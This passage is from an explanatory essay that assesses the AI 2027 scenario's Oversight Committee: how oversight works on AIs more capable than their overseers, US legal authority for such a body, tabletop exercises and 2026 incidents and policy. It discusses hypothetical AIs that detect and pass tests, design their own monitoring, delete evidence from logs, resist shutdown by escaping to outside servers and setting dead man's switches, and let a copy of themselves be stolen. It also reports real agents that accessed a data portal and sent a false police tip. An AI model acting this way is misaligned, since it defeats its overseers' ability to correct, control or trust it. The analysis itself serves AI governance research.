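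In the race ending, OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in mid-2028, after a safety case shows that it would always refuse malicious requests from bad actors. A footnote says that this safety case is true, but Agent-5 is also working toward a takeover of its own. A committee can therefore read an honest and correct safety case about misuse and still learn nothing about the most important risk, an AI takeover.

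China's leaders have the same problem in the slowdown ending. In June 2028, American diplomats tell them that China's AI, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and offer a set of tests that Safer-4 designed. The Chinese have their older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at the datacenters where the tests ran, and the conversation makes no progress. The Americans can easily see the weakness in China's evidence because they are outside the system, but the committee has no outsider in that position.

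### Overseers weaker than what they oversee

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Tony Rost of the Superintelligence Governance Institute studied how oversight changes as a system becomes more capable than its overseers. He rated six existing arrangements, from the rules for sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies. He asked the same six questions of each, including whether anyone outside can correct or halt the system and whether the people it affects can challenge decisions about it.

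Disclosure works at the low end of Rost's scale. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, is a simple statistical model that its owner keeps secret. If a court forced the owner to publish it, anyone with statistical training could assess it. More disclosure doesn't help much with systems at the high end. Rost cites research in which leading AI models were nearly 80 percent accurate at detecting evaluations, and he argues that an evaluator with full access to a model's weights and training logs might still be unable to predict how it will behave in use. He calls this adversarial opacity. His last category, self-referential opacity, covers cases in which the overseen party designs the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results.

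The October committee faces adversarial opacity, since Agent-4 can recognize tests and behaves well in them. By the end of November in the race ending, the problem is self-referential, because Agent-5 designed much of its own monitoring. Rost's example of a self-referential problem is a company marking its own work. The committee's government members come from outside the company, but they would solve this problem only if they brought their own evidence, because an official who reads the same AI-written report as the executives adds a vote but no new information.

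Rost also notes that a nuclear inspector can count centrifuges without being cleverer than the people who built them, while judging what an AI can do is much harder for someone less capable than the AI. This fits the slowdown ending, where the committee's best step, locking the memory bank, didn't require anyone to understand Agent-4's thoughts. A committee in this position would probably do better relying on measures people can verify themselves, such as cut connections, frozen copies and switched-off datacenters.

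The ability to correct or halt a system seems to depend more on how well people design an institution than some of the other qualities Rost rated do. He made all the ratings himself and offers the patterns as hypotheses. His sample also can't show whether oversight of the most capable systems is weak because of their capability or because the arrangements are mostly voluntary.

### Late reports in 2026

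Evidence can reach the authorities very late even when no AI is hiding it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the *Guardian*, TechCrunch and OpenAI's own account, dates the access to June 18. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity after a different incident. It told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the event, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox.

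The prime minister said this was far too slow, as Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The government's agency read the email the next day but didn't notify Australia's signals intelligence agency until September 15 or ask OpenAI for details until September 22. The emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also show delays in Canberra.

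Anthropic had a similar case. It had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide on July 18, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic informed the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

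Both delays are longer than the two-month lead the committee is arguing about. At Agent-4's pace of a year's progress every week, 84 days would be 12 years' progress. The comparison is a little unfair to the committee, because its members work inside the company and should hear of problems before a foreign government or a police department does. But much of OpenAI's delay came before anyone there had noticed what its agent had done, and a seat on a committee wouldn't have shortened that part. An official who joined OpenBrain's management would need their own staff to look through the records, as well as a right to be told about problems.

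### Would Agent-4 go quietly?

Harms finds the Oversight Committee plausible, along with the government's use of defense contracts to half-nationalize the company. He also thinks the race ending gets the mood right. He expects many alarms, all ambiguous enough that people in power learn to ignore them. He doesn't believe the slowdown ending, which he thinks depends on wildly optimistic miracles.

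Harms's first objection is that Agent-4 would anticipate the vote. AI 2027 is on the internet, so Agent-4 will have read it and will know that an oversight committee might shut it down. He expects it to escape from its datacenters as a precaution and to set up dead man's switches that would trigger if OpenBrain turned it off. It could also campaign for recognition as a person, and he thinks countries such as India, Russia and Saudi Arabia would gladly host it in return for its help.

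The AI Futures Project thought it possible, but not most likely, that Agent-4 would escape. People would probably notice eventually, and an AI that already runs the company's research has a lot to lose. The project also listed reasons it might be wrong, including that designing a loyal successor might be difficult. The threat of a shutdown makes escape more attractive. Waiting was sensible if Agent-4 expected the committee to vote 6–4 for racing, but very risky if it thought a vote to slow down was likely.

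Harms also doubts that an American or Chinese leader would take misalignment so seriously. He thinks leaders, who are used to managing people, would decide that the AIs needed better oversight, which is close to the chief executive's compromise. In his view, the company needed to build a fundamentally different kind of mind. He holds this objection less firmly, since leaders with an engineering background might see things differently.

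His objection about rivals is harder to answer. He expects that if one country stops and rolls back its models, the other will overtake it, and that if both stop, people who want to go faster will take the models to other countries. He concludes that only a global moratorium is likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to achieve. In the scenario, DeepCent does catch up, and OpenBrain recovers its lead only because the President gives it most of its American rivals' computing power.

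Kokotajlo has since accepted part of this criticism. In his comments on the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, he calls it a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. He thinks Agent-4 would realistically resist somehow, perhaps by escaping.

A researcher working with the team wrote that later scenario, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events. Its two main changes to the story are that Agent-4 resists and that OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. Before the memo leaks, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and hides the theft from OpenBrain.

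In this version, the committee doesn't exist yet, so it doesn't vote on Agent-4. The President orders OpenBrain's Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other under the supervision of the Department of Energy. In a week they devise and run hundreds of tests that would have taken people months. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has removed the most damaging evidence from its logs and draws attention to whatever looks suspicious about Elara-3, so the human scientists find the results ambiguous.

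AI 2027's committee lacks an independent source of evidence, such as a second AI from a rival company. Here, such an AI gives the White House enough evidence to decide that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned, though not enough to be certain, and the President orders OpenBrain to shut it down. He can do this partly because Elara-3 is available and seems mostly aligned. The author says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, and a less optimistic reader would expect Elara-3 to be misaligned too.

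Agent-4 survives the shutdown by copying itself to cryptocurrency farms and small cloud providers. It also publishes its weights online and offers its services to governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen accept. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee only in November, after moving most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. In the end the AIs make a deal that leaves Earth to humanity and divides the rest of the universe. China's AI gets half, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 and its human allies the remaining quarter.

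### What the choice is worth

In AI 2027, a vote to race leads to nearly everyone's death, while a vote to slow down leads to people surviving, with some of them still in charge. The committee members can't know this in October, so a fair test of their decision has to use the odds as they might have seen them then.

Let *m* be the chance that Agent-4 is misaligned and would take over if OpenBrain continued, and let *s* be the chance that slowing down would prevent this. Let *c* be the expected cost of losing the lead to China, as a fraction of the cost of an AI takeover. Slowing down is the better choice if

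*m* × *s* > *c*.

After the vote, at least four more things have to go well in the slowdown ending. Agent-4 has to accept its restrictions, the researchers have to expose it, they have to find a training method that works within about three months, and DeepCent must not pull far ahead in the meantime. If each has a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all four go well, *s*, is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent. With an even chance that Agent-4 is misaligned, slowing down is worthwhile if the expected harm from losing the lead, *c*, is less than 12 percent of the harm from an AI takeover. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of losing the lead, and that this would be a fifth as bad as a takeover, would put *c* at 10 percent and narrowly vote to slow down.

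If Harms is right, *s* is lower. If slowing down had only a 5 percent chance of preventing a takeover, the threshold would fall to 2.5 percent and the same person would vote to race. Even people who think the danger is great therefore have less reason to vote for a slowdown by one company if they doubt it would work. Harms avoids this problem by calling for a halt in every country, which the committee can't deliver alone.

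In the later scenario, shutting Agent-4 down helps less than it does in AI 2027, but still a good deal. The shutdown comes too late to contain Agent-4, and for a time it leaves the United States behind China, which has a stolen copy. But it denies Agent-4 the largest stock of computing power in the world, which helps Elara-3 catch up and bargain. If OpenBrain had locked Agent-4 down in September, before Chinese hackers stole the copy, that would have helped more than the President's shutdown order in late October.

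A short test would sacrifice much less than a full slowdown, so it would pass at much lower values of *m* and *s*. Its value depends on the committee having enough time to act on the results. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. An oversight body with ten years could run the interrogation many times on many models, and it wouldn't have to decide everything in a single vote with a rival two months behind.

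## Whether US law would allow such a committee

In the scenario, an amendment to a defense contract creates the Oversight Committee, the Defense Production Act helps enlarge it, and nobody challenges either step in court. Companies can agree to extensive government control, so much of the plan needs no new law. But a company's consent can't give officials powers that Congress has withheld, or put private executives in charge of federal powers.

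### What the contract can do

Federal law lets the Department of Defense make other transaction agreements (OTAs) for research and prototypes. An OTA binds both sides, and they can write most of the terms themselves. The terms usually cover what the company will deliver, when it gets paid, who owns the results and how the company must protect them. In June 2025 the department gave OpenAI a prototype OTA worth up to $200 million, so the type of contract in the scenario is realistic.

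OpenBrain's contract also has a DX rating, according to a footnote by the AI Futures Project. The think tank LawAI explains in its memo *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* that the DPA requires companies to perform rated contracts before unrated ones, and DX-rated contracts before DO-rated ones. The rating gives the Pentagon's work priority, but it doesn't give officials a vote on the company's other business.

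The amendment would have to provide those votes. OpenBrain could promise, for example, not to run Agent-4 unless a majority of a joint committee approves. Companies make similar promises to banks, which often require borrowers to get their consent before selling major assets. The OTA statutes don't clearly forbid such a promise to the government, but they authorize agreements about research and prototypes. A committee that manages the funded project fits this purpose well, but if it also decided on consumer products, hiring and all of the company's research, a court could find that the Pentagon had exceeded its authority.

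If OpenBrain ignored a committee vote, the government could stop paying, end the agreement or sue. A judge might award money but hesitate to supervise the training of an AI. So the contract would work mainly while OpenBrain wanted to keep the government's goodwill, which is also its reason for signing.

### Who may use federal power

Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the President nominates senior officers of the United States and the Senate confirms them, but Congress may let the President alone, a department head or a court appoint lower-ranking ones. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) and *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court defined an officer as someone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant federal authority.

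The October committee probably passes this test if it manages only OpenBrain's affairs. The company's power over its models comes from owning them, and members who vote on Agent-4 are using rights that OpenBrain granted by contract. The officials already hold federal positions and can usually take on related duties without a second appointment. No court has ruled on a body quite like this, so this conclusion rests on analogy.

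The larger committee is harder to defend. It heads a project that absorbs five other companies at the President's order, and it ranks above individual leaders in the AIs' chain of command. If it decides how to use the government's powers over industry, or commands AIs that work for the military, its executives are exercising federal authority without a federal appointment, and a contract can't create a federal office for them.

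The President's seat causes another problem, because the Constitution gives him the executive power and makes him commander in chief. A committee could outvote him on a company matter, since the government is only one party to the contract. On a military matter the vote couldn't legally bind him, yet the Spec would apparently tell the AIs to obey the committee. The AIs could then follow the committee's order instead of the President's lawful one.

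Courts also limit how far the government can hand public power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Company* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, with the agreement of most miners, set working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected that the law gave some businesses power over their competitors. But in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court accepted a private company's role in running a telephone subsidy fund because the federal regulator kept control of the decisions.

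The difference between the two cases is roughly whether an official has the final say. On the Oversight Committee, the executives hold about half the votes and can often block the officials. This is harmless when the executives decide what to do with their own company's model, but it looks much more like the coal case if they decide which smaller AI developers may keep their chips. The legal principle is fairly settled, but it is unclear how it would apply to a joint committee.

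### Officials with two employers

Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars executive branch employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, or of any organization the employee serves as an officer or director, count as the employee's own. The section doesn't apply to the President or Vice President, but would apply to the other officials on the committee.

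An official who owned OpenBrain shares would need to sell them or get a waiver before voting on Agent-4. Selling them might not be enough if the official also joined the company's board. In 1996 the Justice Department concluded that officials generally can't serve on an outside organization's board as part of their government job, because they would owe loyalty to both the organization and the government. The federal ethics office made an exception in 2013, but only for nonprofits.

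The drafters could partly avoid this by designating the officials as government representatives and stating that they owe no duty to OpenBrain. The officials might still be managing the company in practice, so a careful ethics lawyer would want a waiver or a statute. Another criminal provision bars companies from supplementing an official's salary for government work, so OpenBrain couldn't pay the officials to sit on the committee.

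Making the executives temporary government employees would solve one problem, but Section 208 would then apply to them too, and almost every vote would affect the value of their own companies. The usual waiver requires the financial interest to be too small to affect the person's judgment, so a chief executive with billions of dollars in company stock would have trouble qualifying.

### A committee that decides

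The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972 covers groups that the President or an agency sets up or uses for advice. These groups must announce their meetings, generally hold them in public, publish their records and have a balanced membership. Meetings can be closed to the public for classified matters or trade secrets. The Act exempts groups made up entirely of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees.

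The Oversight Committee doesn't qualify for this exemption because OpenBrain's executives have votes. In a 2005 case about Vice President Cheney's energy task force, the federal appeals court in Washington held that outsiders could attend a group's meetings without turning it into an advisory committee, as long as they had no vote or veto.

The government would do better to argue that the committee doesn't advise anyone. Federal regulations exclude groups that mainly make or carry out government decisions, if a statute or a presidential directive authorizes this work. An amended OTA is neither, so a challenger could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, though the President could probably fix this by signing a directive. The exclusion also fits the committee better when it makes decisions, as in its vote on Agent-4, than when it gives advice, as when the President consults it about China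 in February 2028.

The closest real case involves the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to study AI and national defense. Its 15 members included senior executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020). The commission met in private and published no notices, agendas or minutes.

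In September 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit group, asked the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence for its records and for access to its meetings. The commission acknowledged the request but didn't otherwise answer it, and EPIC sued two weeks later. In December a federal judge ruled that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records. The government then argued that an agency subject to FOIA couldn't also be an advisory committee. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this argument and held that the commission had to obey both FOIA and the Federal Advisory Committee Act.

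The commission had disclosed thousands of pages by the time it held its first public meeting on July 20, 2020 (EPIC, *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting*, 2020). The two sides settled the following year (Bloomberg Law, *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved*, 2021).

EPIC had also sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which people use to challenge agencies' decisions. The court dismissed those claims because that law defines an agency more narrowly, requiring substantial independent authority. The judge looked for power to investigate or to make final and binding decisions, and influence wasn't enough. He cited an earlier case in which the National Academy of Sciences didn't count as an agency even though it could apparently veto a decision about car emissions.

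The rulings don't clearly apply to the Oversight Committee. Congress had called the commission an establishment in the executive branch, and this wording made it an agency under FOIA. No statute mentions the Oversight Committee. The committee makes binding decisions, which the commission never did, but the court treated authority delegated by statute as the key factor. The committee's authority comes from a contract. The government could argue that the committee is subject to fewer openness laws than the commission, despite having far more power, because Congress played no part in creating it.

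A challenger could reply that FOIA also covers a "Government controlled corporation", since officials hold roughly half the seats at the top of OpenBrain after November. But courts are wary of applying FOIA to bodies close to the President, so his seat might help keep the committee's records closed. A challenger could also point out that the statute made the commission's members federal employees and the commission still had to follow FACA, so temporarily putting executives on the public payroll wouldn't necessarily exempt the committee.

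EPIC waited about ten months from its request to the first open meeting. A group that sued on the same schedule after the October 2027 vote would attend its first meeting in August 2028, a month after the United States and China agree on Consensus-1 in the slowdown ending.

### What the DPA allows

The DPA powers most relevant to the November merger are in Title I. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), by a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates a well-established power from two broader ones.

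The established power lets the government move its orders to the front of the queue. This power would already help OpenBrain, because a company with a rated contract can place rated orders with its own suppliers. If OpenBrain needed datacenter time for its Pentagon work, it could demand that time from a cloud company ahead of other customers. It would have to pay the regular price, and the cloud company would stay in business.

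The broader powers let the President make companies accept contracts and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defense. Datacenters are facilities, so the government has a serious argument that the wording covers them. During the Korean War, it used the allocation power to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. LawAI says that no administration has used the power since the Cold War, while Rozenshtein counts some redirection of medical supplies during the pandemic as a use of it. Neither describes a President using it to close a company's line of business and give the equipment to a competitor.

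The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists two of the findings the President must also make. The material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and the government must be unable to meet its needs without significantly disrupting the civilian market. Advanced AI chips could plausibly qualify in 2027. The government would find it harder to explain why the defense need requires rivals to stop their own research.

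Some critics say the Act is about producing things and can't be used to restrict them. LawAI finds that argument legally dubious and says the government could in theory order a company to prioritize other work over building dangerous models. It calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act, and thinks a full AI licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation.

The Act no longer lets the President take the datacenters. The 1950 version let him requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A forced sale to OpenBrain looks very much like a requisition, and the rivals' lawyers would argue that Congress had deliberately removed the power.

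Even the remaining powers depend on Congress renewing them. The main ones lapsed for part of October and November 2025. The latest extension, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), runs only to December 11, 2026. The President signed it in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A pending House bill, which a committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would extend the powers to September 2031 but limit the first title to declared emergencies and disasters. That limit might not stop the merger, since the President can declare a national emergency himself.

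### What a lawsuit could stop

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thought the government had a reasonable case for demanding the existing model on different terms. He thought it had a weaker case for making Anthropic retrain the model, because the retrained model would be a new product, and courts are skeptical when agencies find vast powers in vague laws. Hegseth instead designated the company a supply chain risk on February 27. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) described the designation as political theater in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*.

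The dispute left the Act's broader powers untested. President Trump says existing laws can rein in AI, but experts warn that nobody has tried them on the most advanced models, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*.

A company that received such an order would probably obey under protest, since refusal is a crime, and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes grant these within days. A judge could freeze the transfer of chips and staff while the case continued. If the government won, the Fifth Amendment would still require it to pay fair compensation for any property it took. In the story, the companies give up this payment, which would have been enormous.

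A lawsuit could ruin the plan even if the companies eventually lost, because even a fast case can take weeks. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills on April 8, 1952, to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later, on June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, because Congress hadn't authorized the seizure. Safer-1 makes AI research 20 times as fast, so in 55 days OpenBrain would do the equivalent of three years' research without its rivals' chips, and DeepCent would be working throughout. The President therefore has good reason to buy the companies' cooperation first.

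Their consent also removes most of the people who could sue. In 2008 the Federal Reserve demanded almost 80 percent of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan. AIG's board accepted, but a shareholder sued. In 2015 a judge found that the Federal Reserve had no authority to take the shares, even with the board's consent, but awarded no damages. An appeals court threw out the claim in 2017 because only AIG could bring it, and AIG had chosen not to. The case supports the scenario's assumption that a deal can survive even if it isn't clearly lawful.

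Even if everyone agrees, one reason for the President to use the DPA is that it gives companies legal protection. The Act shields them from damages when they obey an order under it, even if a court later finds the order invalid. It also gives them a defense against antitrust suits for actions under a voluntary agreement that the President has approved. A merger of the six leading AI companies would otherwise invite such suits from states and customers. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists both protections among the few sections that don't expire. It is much less certain that the antitrust defense would cover a permanent merger, because it was written for companies that cooperate while remaining separate.

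### Directors and shareholders

Most large American companies follow Delaware corporate law, which puts the board of directors in charge. Directors must act with care and in the interests of the company and its shareholders. Courts rarely second-guess a business decision by informed directors with no personal stake in it. A board could therefore accept government oversight to protect its contracts or avoid something worse, and shareholders would have little chance of overturning the decision.

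A company's board can't hand over all of its duties. In 2024 a Delaware judge ruled that the investment bank Moelis had given away too much in a contract that let its founder veto much of the board's work. The state legislature responded by letting companies make such promises to current or prospective shareholders. In the scenario the government is neither a current nor a prospective shareholder, so an agreement that let the Oversight Committee run OpenBrain could be challenged. To reduce that risk, the government could buy a share, or the directors could keep the right to overrule the committee and accept the consequences of breaking the contract if they did.

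Shareholders of the five rivals would have a better case. The rivals' leaders accept token payments for their companies' valuable computing power and receive positions for themselves in the merged project. Delaware courts examine a deal much more closely when the people who approved it gained something that other shareholders didn't. The leaders would need to show that the price and process were fair, or rely on the DPA's protection for companies that follow orders. A company that sold nearly all its assets would also normally need a shareholder vote.

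Directors also have a duty to monitor serious risks. In 2019 Delaware's highest court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, who had no system for overseeing food safety before a deadly listeria outbreak. OpenBrain's directors have a memo warning that their main product may be working against them. They could defend a considered decision to continue, but it would be harder to defend ignoring the later memos, as the company does in the race ending. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This legal form gives a board more freedom to vote for a slowdown that costs shareholders money.

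OpenBrain seems to be publicly traded, because its shares help lead the stock market's rise in 2026. A listed company generally has four business days to report a major agreement outside its ordinary business, and an agreement that gave officials votes over its most important product would almost certainly count. It must also report changes among its directors and top executives. These rules now apply to a real AI company, Anthropic, which went public on November 19, 2026, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*.

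Investors have no general right to learn everything important about a company, but they can sue if it misleads them, including with half-truths. OpenBrain could stay silent about some of Agent-4's test results, but it would risk a lawsuit by telling investors that its AI was trustworthy while withholding the alignment team's memo. Securities rules keep classified information out of public filings, so the government could hide much of the committee's work by classifying it. The company would still have to avoid false statements about the rest.

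### Existing seats for people the government approves

The government already has a say in who oversees some private companies. When a foreign owner controls a company that handles American secrets, the Defense Department can require the company to appoint outside directors whom the department approves. These directors are American citizens with security clearances and no previous ties to the company or its owner. Together with cleared company managers on the board, they form a government security committee, which protects classified information and enforces export rules. The American subsidiary of the British arms maker BAE Systems works this way.

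These directors are private citizens, so they avoid the problem of working for two employers. Their committee has a narrow job and doesn't decide what the company should research or sell. The government also has a simple way to enforce the agreement, because a company that breaks it loses access to classified work.

Reviews of foreign takeovers have produced stronger arrangements. When the Japanese company SoftBank bought Sprint in 2013, Sprint had to accept a government-approved security director. Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in 2025 gave the government a "golden share" that lets the President name a director and block decisions such as moving the headquarters. The share is the nearest precedent for a government vote on a company's business. But the government could demand it because a foreign buyer needed its permission, and OpenBrain has no foreign buyer.

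The government could also gain votes at OpenBrain by buying shares. In 2025 it took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat and with a promise to support the board in most votes. Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies*, reported that a Senate panel wanted limits on such investments by the Pentagon, regular briefings and a board to oversee them. If Congress passes rules like these, they may restrict the purchase of voting shares in OpenBrain.

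A lawful version of the October committee could borrow from these examples. OpenBrain's board would appoint outsiders with security clearances and government approval, and would promise not to use a suspect model without their consent. The White House would lose direct control because its officials wouldn't vote, but the outsiders could still stop OpenBrain from using Agent-4.

### Consent, Congress and the courts

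The scenario's steps need different kinds of authority. The last column separates settled law from argument.

| Step | What it needs | State of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Officials inspect OpenBrain's models and advise its leaders | OpenBrain's consent | Settled |
| OpenBrain promises not to use Agent-4 without the committee's approval | OpenBrain's consent | Probably lawful, but untested |
| Officials become directors of OpenBrain | Conflict-of-interest waivers or a statute | The conflict rule is settled, but waivers depend on the case |
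| Executives share in federal decisions | A statute, with an official having the final say | The principle is settled, but its application is arguable |
| OpenBrain's defense work gets priority at datacenters | The DPA, if Congress keeps renewing it | Settled |
| The President closes rivals' AI projects and transfers their chips | The rivals' consent or a new statute | Arguable, and a court could well block it if they sued |
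| The committee meets in secret | At least a presidential directive | Arguable |

Congress could remove most of these doubts with one statute that created the committee, provided for its members' appointment, let an official make the final decision on federal matters, and specified which records stay secret. It did much of this for the AI commission in 2018. But in the scenario's October 2027, many legislators say their top priority is stopping AI. If the White House asked them for a committee, they might instead pass a law ordering OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4.

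## The committee compared with the authors' exercises and US practice in 2026

Even if the courts allowed an Oversight Committee, a real White House might not want one. AI 2027 bases its expectations partly on exercises in which people acted out AI crises. Since the scenario was published, the US government has had to deal with real AI systems that broke into other companies' computers, and it has tried several kinds of oversight.

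### How the exercises work

About 25 tabletop exercises informed the AI Futures Project's scenario. In a tabletop exercise, a small group acts out a crisis, and each player takes the part of a person or organization with some influence over it.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler described a game that the AI 2027 team ran after the scenario came out. A dozen people took part. One played the President, another his chief of staff, and a third the entire AI safety movement. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, during which AI improved at the scenario's pace. A facilitator from the team guided the game, and the players pursued their characters' goals using what they knew about AI and national security.

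Adler played the AI and rolled dice to learn its values. The AI turned out not to be evil, but it would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity. Because the values depend on dice, the organizers can't choose to make the AI misaligned in every game. If the other players don't know the result, they face the same problem as the committee, which has to decide what to do with Agent-4 without knowing its goals.

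The team has also changed the starting conditions. In one version, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI and led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another, only China was this competent and worried, and the AIs won easily. The outcome seems to depend heavily on how the organizers characterize the American government. The scenario's White House is nervous about Agent-4 but unwilling to lose its lead.

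### What players do about AI companies

The team doesn't seem to have published a count of how often its players set up a joint committee. The think tank RAND has published results from similar exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarized six runs of one called Two Moonshots, in which players advised the President on national security. The players first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion on building artificial general intelligence within 12 months. Then a leading American company, which said it had already achieved artificial general intelligence, asked the government for direct support.

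The players wanted a framework that would let the government and AI companies work together as the technology became more powerful. They often favored investment and looser energy rules, and they saw chances to give companies access to classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to check the companies' technical claims. None of these measures puts officials in a company's management. But the government has leverage over a company that needs public money or classified data, so a joint committee could grow out of a request for either.

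Predd and colleagues found that players who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. The scenario's committee divides in much the same way. Players who expected whoever built the technology first to gain a lasting advantage wanted a response so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. The White House takes a shortcut of this kind in AI 2027 when it amends an existing defense contract.

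A second report with the same main title, RAND's *Infinite Potential* on the Robot Insurgency scenario, covers four runs of an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis. RAND chose that forum in advance, so the exercise can't show whether a government would invent a new one. But it does suggest an obvious alternative to the Oversight Committee, in which the President could consult his existing advisers and then give the company an order.

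In Intelligence Rising, a game about an AI race, players represent both private companies and governments. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025), which draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years, reports that corporate and national interests were hard to align. A joint committee is one response to that problem, but the finding doesn't favor it over regulation, nationalization or a contract.

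### What role-play can and can't show

An exercise can reveal moves that a scenario's writers would have missed. If different groups of players keep running into the same conflict, it probably doesn't depend on one person's imagination. It is much harder to learn from an exercise how likely an institution is to exist.

Suppose that players had set up a joint committee in 15 of the 25 games. If the games were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 80 percent. They aren't really independent, because the same team designed them and brings its own view of how AI will develop. With a correlation of 0.2 between any two games, 25 games would contain only as much information as

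25 / (1 + 24 × 0.2) ≈ 4 independent games.

Even a precise estimate would only describe how players behave. A player acting as the President can create a committee in one sentence, while a real President has to deal with lawyers, agencies that disagree, and companies that may sue. Such games therefore probably make new institutions look easier to create than they are.

The exercises may also make oversight look more effective than it would be. Adler noted that his plans were probably worse than a superintelligence's. A human player can't imitate Agent-5's ability to control what a committee believes, so an exercise in which the committee keeps control is weak evidence that a real committee would.

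### The September accord

The Trump administration's AI task force is the real body that most resembles the committee. It follows an accord that the President signed with company leaders on September 29, 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections and after OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

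In AI 2027, the committee is formed after a *New York Times* story about warnings from OpenBrain's staff. On the day of the real accord, the *Times*, which had seen company emails, reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its worst known incident, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The executives were already on their way to lunch at the White House, though, and the government responded with an agreement with the whole industry.

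The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the accord. The companies promised controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and staff with enough authority to keep the models from hacking into other systems. They also promised to have an independent auditor check the controls, and to set up a board committee at each company to read the auditor's reports.

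Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised to. The accord allows that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that how to address the risks was still under discussion.

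Trump also suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", but he didn't say who would serve on it or whether it could give a company orders. By coincidence, the scenario's October committee also appears to have ten members.

### The AI task force

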